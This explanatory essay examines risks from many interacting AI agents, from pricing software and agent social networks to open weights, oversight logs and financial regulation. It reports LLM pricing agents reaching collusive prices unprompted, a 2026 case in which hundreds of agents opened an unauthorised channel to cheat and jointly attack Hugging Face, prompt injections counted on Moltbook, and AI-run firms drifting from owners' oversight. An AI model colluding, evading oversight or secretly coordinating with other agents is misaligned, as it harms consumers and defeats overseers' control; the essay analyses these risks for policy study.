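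The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had records of stations' prices but not of which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Because a station might adopt the software when its margins were changing anyway, they also used brand headquarters' decisions about adoption to help isolate the software's effect on margins.

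In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by an average of 9% at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopters without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents.

If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The increase also began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as we would expect if the programs needed time to learn. But nobody outside the firms could inspect the programs. Two stations might have bought from the same vendor, so some of the effect could have come from a shared design.

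AI agents built on language models don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had such agents set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. They wanted to know whether the agents would reach high prices without anyone instructing or intending them to collude, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the question. In the original experiments, pairs of GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 rounds.

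The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. One version stressed long-run profit, while another added that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Prices were lower with the second version but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning and identified the avoidance of price wars as one cause of the high prices. They found similar behaviour in auctions.

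Agents can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), simulated firms sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The agents tended to specialise in different products, so each faced less competition. In the bicycle-light market, one firm's agent might focus on front lights and a rival's on rear ones.

All these simulations leave out new competitors, large customers who negotiate, and managers who overrule the software. But together with the German data, they make tacit collusion the best-supported harm from interacting pricing systems. It may also be the hardest to notice from inside a firm. If the marketing manager's agent and her rivals' agents all raise their prices, her reports will show healthy profits and she will have no reason to look for a fault.

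### Agents that work together uninvited

AI agents can also coordinate when their developer meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the investigators, Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few separate escapes, or one agent that had started several helpers. Instead, separate agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate.

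Unlike in the market examples, the individual agents in this case were also misbehaving. According to Cotra, the teams had formed to pursue ways of cheating. But a developer that tests one isolated instance will not learn what hundreds can do together, and any estimate that treats 1,200 instances as independent risks will be badly wrong if the instances can exchange messages.

A much larger group of agents had shown far less coordination on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. It opened on January 28, 2026, and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six early studies of Moltbook along with other reports. Security researchers found that only about 17,000 people controlled all those accounts, and one showed that a single agent could register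 hundreds of thousands. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many participants there were, and rules for agents' identity would have to address this problem.

There were attempts at influence. One of the studies found 506 prompt injection attacks (text meant to hijack an agent that reads it) in about 22,600 posts and comments from the first three days. Another found that 18.4% of posts contained language urging action. But most comments never received a reply, and the few replies usually came within seconds. Conversations on Reddit, the human site that Moltbook imitates, ran much deeper and lasted longer.

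Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured whether the agents changed one another over time. The average content of the posts soon stabilized, but individual agents stayed different from each other and barely adapted to those they interacted with. No agent had a lasting influence, and the group reached no consensus. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' lack of a shared memory of what they had discussed.

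A shared task may explain much of the difference between the two cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could all use the same discoveries, whereas an agent on Moltbook gained nothing in particular by acting on a stranger's post. The later agents were probably also more capable. Neither case shows how often agents coordinate in ordinary office work, but Moltbook is good evidence that putting many agents in contact doesn't by itself make them act as a group.

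Agents sometimes cause harm by failing to coordinate. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors. The paper distinguishes miscoordination, where agents want the same thing but get in each other's way, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion against other people's interests. In one small experiment, language models trained on different countries' driving conventions had trouble coordinating to make way for an emergency vehicle. Buying different systems may protect firms against shared failures, but it can make miscoordination more likely.

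Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that raise these risks. One is selection pressure, where competition favours some kinds of agents over others even if no one wants the result.

### Firms that trade mostly with each other

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is the best-known account of where selection pressure might lead. "Multipolar" means having many powerful AI systems rather than one. In his main story, which he calls the Production Web, competing developers sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it.

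The most automated firms make deals the fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Some of them supply materials, energy, buildings and robots, so together they need little from anyone else. They replace their workers on generous terms and stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without the usual records. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people are sure the firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. In the end, the firms use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

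Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks keep up by automating themselves. All end the same way because competition to produce more drives them. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, whoever is in front. Correcting or shutting down one company would achieve little, since another would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the pressure to compete as well as making each system safe.

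Other alignment researchers questioned whether the story depends on interaction. They argued that a firm whose AI system served its shareholders well might automate everything and invest heavily, but the shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If the firm destroys their water supply, its AI system has failed them, which is the familiar problem of a single system not doing what its owner wants. An AI chief executive that did serve its owners would warn the board and help it negotiate with other firms long before that happened.

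Critch replied that serving one's owners is a matter of degree. In his view, a board would at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course, then drop the meetings because they slowed the company down. Every board might want the others to stop doing this, yet they might fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts such agreements. Small errors also add up. If an owner would approve of 99.99% of a system's decisions, and the errors are independent, the chance that the owner would approve of 10,000 decisions in a row is only 37%.

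This reply explains how control could weaken, but not why firms would carry on until people had no water. Unlike petrol station owners whose software keeps prices high, the owners in Critch's story suffer along with everyone else, so they would have a strong reason to act. His story therefore depends on them noticing too late or being unable to agree.

The two sides also disagree about how much a firm loses by continuing to consult people. Critch's critics think the loss is very small. Critch accepts that it may be small in the long run but expects it to matter a great deal early on, when firms that ignore human values could quickly outcompete the rest. Suppose consulting people slows a firm's growth, so that its size relative to its rivals falls by 1% a year. After 50 years it would still be about 61% as large as they are, big enough to look after its owners. If the fall were 10% a year,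 it would be about 0.5% as large. Nobody has measured this loss for AI-run firms, because hardly any exist yet.

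## How the number of users and developers changes the total effect

Even when AI agents don't influence one another, their separate effects add up. A rough estimate of the total is

total effect = users × delegated tasks per user × net effect per task

The net effect of a task is its benefits minus its costs, including costs to people other than the user. If 10,000 managers each delegate one competitor report a week, and each report is worth $50 more than it costs, the total net benefit is $500,000 a week.

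The formula is true by definition if the last term is an average over all the tasks people delegate, but it can mislead when someone measures the terms separately. Suppose 900 people each delegate one task a week worth $20, and 100 people each delegate 50 tasks a week worth $2 each. A survey that asks all 1,000 what their typical task is worth gives an average of $18.20. Multiplying this by the average of 5.9 tasks per user and by 1,000 users gives about $107,000 a week, but the true total is only $28,000. Heavy users delegate most of the tasks, so the value of their tasks should have the most weight in the average.

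The terms also affect one another. A report on competitors is less of an advantage once every rival has one, so the effect per task can fall as the number of users rises. Delegating more tasks also gives people more results to check, and the manager gains little from ten reports if she has time to read only two.

### More code than finished software

Software is the best place to test this because programmers adopted agents early and record almost every step of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

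By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total rose 3.1-fold, which implies that the number of active developers also grew by about half. The pull requests had not become smaller, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Other things changed at the company besides AI use, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

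The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reversals would not reveal code that is merely harder to maintain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19.

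A pull request is only one step towards software that someone can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

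| Output | Multiple of level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure may be somewhat too low, because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate the contribution of agents that work alone.

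They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. If we set both to 1 before AI, a standard form of such a model is

Y = [θX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The data on autocomplete fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25, which gives

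Y = (0.75X⁻³ + 0.25H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1 while X grows without limit, Y approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, and releases, after all five later stages, by about 9%. Agents have raised releases by more than this, apparently because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, but they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the work people still do.

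Finished software also needs users. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of new products also rose in Google's Play Store and the Chrome Web Store. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new products over their first three months stayed flat or fell, as measured by downloads or, for Apple, by ratings. A growing share of them had almost no users. The extra products may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Books may be following a similar pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that the number of new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

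The additional code may still be useful despite these results. App stores leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a tool with only twelve users can be very valuable to those users. But estimating the total benefit from the amount of code would greatly overstate it.

### When one decision is enough

Some harms depend less on the volume of work than on the number of people who can decide to do something. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a dangerous virus, it matters little whether a second developer does the same. The important quantity is the chance that at least one of them does. If n actors decide independently, and each makes the harmful decision with probability p, this chance is

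P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, each actor's independent chance of acting, is 0.1%, the chance that at least one acts is about 1% for ten actors, 63% for a thousand and 95% for three thousand. A company that runs a thousand agents can decide once not to publish any of their work, while a thousand companies with one agent each would each make that decision separately, even if they did the same amount of work.

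New actors may also be less careful than the first ones. If ten leading developers each have a 0.1% chance of making the harmful decision, and a hundred followers each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one makes it is 64%, and the followers account for almost all of that risk.

Good intentions don't remove the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone. Any member can take some action without the others' agreement, and its value is the same whoever takes it. Each member estimates that value with an independent error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the group acts too often, a result known as the unilateralist's curse.

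Let V be the true value of the action, and let F(d) be the probability that a member's error is at most d. If V is negative, each member correctly holds back with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one of N members acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors. A single member would wrongly act 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four members acts is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but the release required only one person who thought the rabbits would do little harm.

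The unilateralist's curse applies better to publishing model weights than to selling access, because publication can't be undone. Replication makes the curse worse by increasing the number of developers who could publish. Commercial rivalry adds a separate problem, since a developer may publish for profit even if it thinks the world will be worse off.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. This requires members to know roughly how many others could act, which is difficult when developers keep their work secret.

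A common objection is that lone dissenters have done much good. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history may not support more conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies often had other reasons for discouraging independent action too much. The curse could have helped correct this and still be dangerous where little else holds people back.

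### Actors who judge alike

All of these calculations, including the one for a thousand actors who each have a 0.1% chance of error, assume that errors are independent. But if everyone asks the same AI model whether to go ahead, their decisions may match.

| How they judge | Chance of any error | Average number in error when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| In ten groups of 100 that each judge identically | 1% | About 100 |
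| All identically | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The expected number of errors is one in every row. Which row is safest depends on how the harm grows with the number of errors. If the first error does all the damage, as it might when someone publishes a weapon design, actors who judge alike are much safer. If the harm grows faster than the number of errors, independent actors are safer.

Similar judgement also makes it more likely that everyone misses a good idea. If an action's benefit equals one standard deviation of the error in actors' judgement, five independent actors will almost certainly include one who takes it, but five who judge identically will all reject it 16% of the time. Independence makes it more likely that at least one actor goes ahead, which can be valuable among researchers but is risky among people who might publish dangerous information.

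People who use similar systems can still have different intentions, though. Among a million people with identical agents, a few may want to commit a crime, and a trick that gets past one agent's safeguards will probably work on all of them. Similarity between agents can therefore make a shared weakness more harmful without making it less likely that someone acting alone will deliberately misuse one.

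### Who uses AI in different countries

Countries differ in how many people use AI, how much they use it and what they gain from each task. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. The share was 28.8% in the "Global North", a group of mostly richer countries, and 16.2% in the "Global South". The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3%. The United States, home to many leading developers, ranked 21st at 33.0%, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*.

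Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) had put the shares three months earlier at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. The gap therefore widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. The South's share grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% compared with 4.7%, but the North's share remained about 1.8 times as large.

These figures are a poor measure of delegation. They count a single visit to any of 19 AI tools as use, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, which also reports doubts about the estimates for countries where few people use Microsoft's products. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* notes that Microsoft doesn't yet count some newer services, and that including them should raise China's share in particular.

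Differences in the amount of use can be much larger. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times higher in Singapore. These figures cover only Claude, so they understate AI use in countries that prefer a rival product. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that use was still uneven and that income per person explained the pattern well, a claim that *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes.

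Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests a smaller gap between countries among programmers. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, whose lead over other countries was modest and shrinking. Programmers everywhere have computers, internet access and technical skills, which many other people in poorer countries lack.

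Counts of agents can also be misleading if they ignore population. In mid-March 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard found 85,000 active OpenClaw instances in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. China has about four times as many people, so the United States had more than twice as many instances per person.

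Richer countries will probably gain more at first, both because more of their people use AI and because an hour saved is worth more money there. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour of work at $40 an hour, but at $2 an hour it has to save ten hours. Cheap models could reduce this difference, and AI help may be worth more where specialists are scarce. A student with no tutor, for example, may gain more from an AI system than one whose parents already pay for lessons. Blu Radio reports that requests for help with schoolwork are especially common in the Global South, according to Microsoft's data on its Copilot assistant.

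A country can also gain from AI without developing it, as Microsoft argues about Britain, but part of what its firms pay for AI goes to developers abroad. The harms can also fall on people other than those who benefit. People who never use AI can still suffer if criminals use it to attack their hospital or bank.

### Wide access and the balance of power

People who favour wide access worry about what a single dominant actor could do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and these people can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could replace them would no longer need their consent, especially if nobody else had systems of similar ability. This is the best argument against leaving the most capable systems to one company or government, because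 it applies even if that company or government can be trusted today. Its leaders may change, and other people may then have no way to resist them.

Wide access also makes it more likely that someone will find a problem. If each independent group has a 5% chance of discovering a flaw in a popular program, at least one of a hundred groups will almost certainly find it. Competition can also spread the benefits by lowering prices. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones, a saving that matters most to users with little money.

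The opposing case depends on how much damage one person can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Even if nearly everyone had behaved responsibly, the few who didn't would still have destroyed cities. If AI makes some comparable weapon easy to build, a balance of power gives little protection, because the threat of retaliation can't deter a person who doesn't care about it.

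Carelessness is a more ordinary problem. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some Chinese users of OpenClaw called themselves "lobster victims", after the software's logo, when their agents deleted documents or did not follow instructions. Most of these accidents mainly hurt the user, but an agent with access to customers' records or a company's payments can also harm others.

Wide access can also pressure people to delegate more than they would choose, as competition does to the boards in Critch's story. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million when both have staff check their agents' work. A firm that stops checking while its rival continues earns $12 million and leaves the rival with $6 million. If both stop, each earns $8 million. Each firm earns more by stopping, whatever its rival does, so both stop and end up worse off. Employees can face similar pressure from their employers.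 OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that people at many Chinese companies might lose their jobs for not using it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, according to He et al. Concentrating AI in fewer hands would not necessarily relieve the pressure on employees, since a dominant employer could demand delegation too.

Much of the dispute depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. More capable agents help both, but a defender may have to repair thousands of computers, while an attacker needs only one that still has the flaw. Time and money can reduce the attacker's advantage in software, but they may not do so for a new biological virus, because people can't be updated like computers. The case for wide access is therefore much stronger for an agent that writes competitor reports than for one that can design pathogens.

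"Wide access" can mean that many people rent an agent from one company or that they can run it themselves. If a million people rent it, many of them benefit, but they provide little independent check on the company's power because it can change the agent or cut them off. Publishing the weights removes this dependence for everyone, including criminals. Users still don't have equal power, because a government or large company can afford to run far more instances. Open weights may therefore do little to help citizens resist a powerful state while still giving a criminal enough capability to attack a small business.

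## Governing systems that exist in many copies

When fewer companies supply AI agents, a regulator can supervise each one more closely, but a fault at one supplier affects more firms. Suppose a regulator can carry out 20 thorough inspections a year, and 10,000 firms use AI agents, divided equally among independent suppliers. With five suppliers, the regulator can inspect each one four times a year, but with 500, only once every 25 years. However, a fault that inspectors miss at one supplier affects 2,000 firms if there are five suppliers and 20 firms if there are 500.

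A market can also have both disadvantages. If the 500 companies build their agents on three base models, the regulator still has 500 companies to inspect, and a flaw in one model may reach more than 3,000 firms. Governments can try to stop a capability from spreading this far, or let it spread and look for ways to supervise the result.

### Delaying the spread

Staged release and restricted access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used in 2026, limit who can use an existing system. Export controls on AI chips limit who can train a new one. Limits on open weights would stop developers from publishing models that anyone can copy.

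In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner objected to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The plan was to track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft, and build safeguards into models. Toner agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, but she thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would fail and would take away a lot of freedom in the meantime.

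Toner's argument depends on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the best systems can currently do, and reaching it takes more and more chips. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. To keep it from spreading, a government would have to watch more people each year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

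As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could enforce them to some extent because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, since the largest computing clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of them. They are a much weaker bottleneck for running a model that another developer has trained and published. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

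She therefore proposes that governments make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which defenders can prepare. They can lengthen this buffer by using targeted restrictions to postpone wide availability and better forecasts to give defenders an earlier start. Some developers already run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and the results could give defenders early warning.

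### What defenders can do in a few months

The lag of open-weight models suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months. The buffer may be longer if a developer first keeps a capability private, because most estimates compare only public models. It can also be much shorter. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

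How much a buffer is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every h months. After a buffer of B months, the share still vulnerable is

S = 2^(−B/h)

If h, the time it takes to fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers, is two months, 25% are still vulnerable after four months and 9% after seven. If h is a year, as it might be for industrial equipment that operators can rarely switch off, the figures are 79% and 67%. The three extra months reduce the number of vulnerable computers by nearly two-thirds in the first case but only about a sixth in the second. Delaying a capability achieves little if defenders don't use the time to fix their systems.

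For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other infrastructure what to expect, building the best available models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not a specialist in either field. Operators could install a software update or buy masks within a few months, but a new kind of vaccine would almost certainly take longer than the buffer.

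Governments that start writing rules only when a capability appears will usually be late. Britain's regime for critical suppliers to banks took about five years to go from warning to supervision, roughly ten times as long as the buffer. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) records that in 2021 a Bank of England committee called attention to the risk of relying on a few suppliers. The government announced a response in 2022, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first suppliers came under supervision in July 2026. A regulator needs its powers, budget and staff before the buffer begins.

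Bernardi and colleagues give a more general account of what preparation involves. They distinguish changing which AI capabilities exist and how they spread from adaptation, which means reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Adaptation can happen at three points. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff contact details off the web or by making punishment more likely.
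- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company could plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which to trust.

China's limits on OpenClaw in government offices were a form of avoidance, because they kept the agent away from sensitive computers without stopping its spread elsewhere.

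Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They admit this can be slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They make no claims about how well their suggested measures would work, so the framework can help find options but is not evidence that adaptation will be enough.

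During the buffer, defenders can use better models than most attackers can. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, on the grounds that export controls can't keep up with a technology so easy to copy. But thousands of organisations have to install such a system before it protects them, and many are slow to adopt new technology, while attackers can get a new capability with a single download.

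### The case for restriction

Restriction has the advantage that a government or developer can reverse it. A company that withholds a model's weights today can publish them next year, but it can't take them back once it has published them. Waiting therefore keeps both options open while nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

It also lets the developer refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that these protections disappear when someone seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can run a capable model on local hardware.

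Finally, some harms may be too large or too hard to prepare for. Toner accepts that defenders could run out of time if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Toner and the advocates of restriction often disagree less than they appear to. She supports the current practice, in which new frontier models stay closed and open equivalents follow months or years later. When she asks advocates what they have in mind, she reports, many want a delay of only a year or two. That is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it would still be several times longer than today's lag. American or European limits would achieve little without China's agreement, because Chinese developers published many of the leading open-weight models of 2026.

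Restriction can also worsen common failures. If only three companies may offer a capability, more customers depend on each of them. When Anthropic withdrew its most capable models in June 2026, every customer who relied on them lost access at the same time.

Temporarily restricting a specific capability makes most sense when it could cause deaths on a large scale and defenders have a plan for using the extra months. Restriction makes little sense for an agent that writes reports on competitors, because it poses no comparable threat.

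### Identifying agents and keeping records

Once many agents are in use, a supervisor first has to know which ones are acting and what they are doing. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assess three ways to find out. An agent identifier shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens so that someone can step in. An activity log records what the agent did so that investigators can reconstruct it later.

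Suppose the bicycle-light firm's agent places an order on a supplier's website. The supplier could learn from an identifier that it is dealing with an agent and which company is responsible for it. To help with failures shared by many agents, the identifier would also have to include the base model, the harness version and any skills the agent uses. If 300 agents from 40 brands all ordered the wrong quantity on the same morning, the errors would look like 40 separate mistakes to a supplier or regulator who had only the brand names. With the added details, they could see that the agents share one skill.

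Identifiers are of little use if anyone can create thousands of them, as people could with accounts on Moltbook, the social network for agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to a person or company that is accountable for its actions. They also discuss ways to certify an agent's properties and undo its actions. A person who runs an open-weight agent at home could still remove its identifier, but a bank could refuse payment instructions from any agent without one. Such a rule applies where agents need someone else's cooperation, so it doesn't depend on controlling every copy.

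Agents' logs are much easier to keep than to read. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee. But if 10,000 agents each take 500 steps a day, they produce five million log entries. A person who reads one entry every ten seconds for eight hours gets through 2,880, so reading everything would take more than 1,700 people. Supervisors will have to read samples or use other AI systems to search the logs, and a model that checks agents may miss the same mistakes that the agents made.

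Logs can also reveal a lot about the people who use agents. The bicycle-light firm's log would show which rivals it watches and what prices it is considering. If one company stores such records for thousands of firms, it gains valuable secrets and power over its customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* raises concerns about both privacy and the concentration of power. One way to reduce them is to let each firm keep its own log and hand over the relevant part only after an incident.

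### Reporting faults that look small

Firms can notice a common fault much sooner if they pool their reports. Suppose a base model makes a particular serious error once in 10,000 tasks, and a firm gives its agent 2,000 tasks a year. The firm will see the error about once in five years and will probably treat it as bad luck. Together, a thousand such firms will see it about 200 times a year. If they all report it to one place and name the base model, the pattern should be clear within weeks.

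Few existing rules are designed to catch a minor error repeated across many firms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois law requires reports of certain safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties apply to developers of the most advanced models and cover severe events, so a wrong price in a competitor report would not trigger them, however many firms received it.

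Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Near-misses are useful because they are far more common than disasters. The FCA also plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents that act for customers, covering the agents' identity and how much authority they have. Outside finance, insurers might have collected similar information about failures from the firms they cover, but some are excluding AI claims instead.

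### When many firms depend on one supplier

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating dependence on a shared supplier as a risk in itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for computing services. Regulators combine these registers to see which suppliers the whole sector depends on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that regulators then consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, whether firms use it for critical functions, and how easily those firms could replace it.

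In November 2025, the regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Regulators can now directly examine how these companies manage risk, whereas before DORA they mostly had to ask each bank how it managed its suppliers.

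Britain's regime works in a similar way. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", which the Bank of England and two other regulators jointly oversee. In July 2026 it designated the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as the UK government announced in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In November it added five more, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

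OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. By late November, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers. When a bank relies on a base model rented through Amazon's cloud, the regulators therefore oversee Amazon but not the model's supplier.

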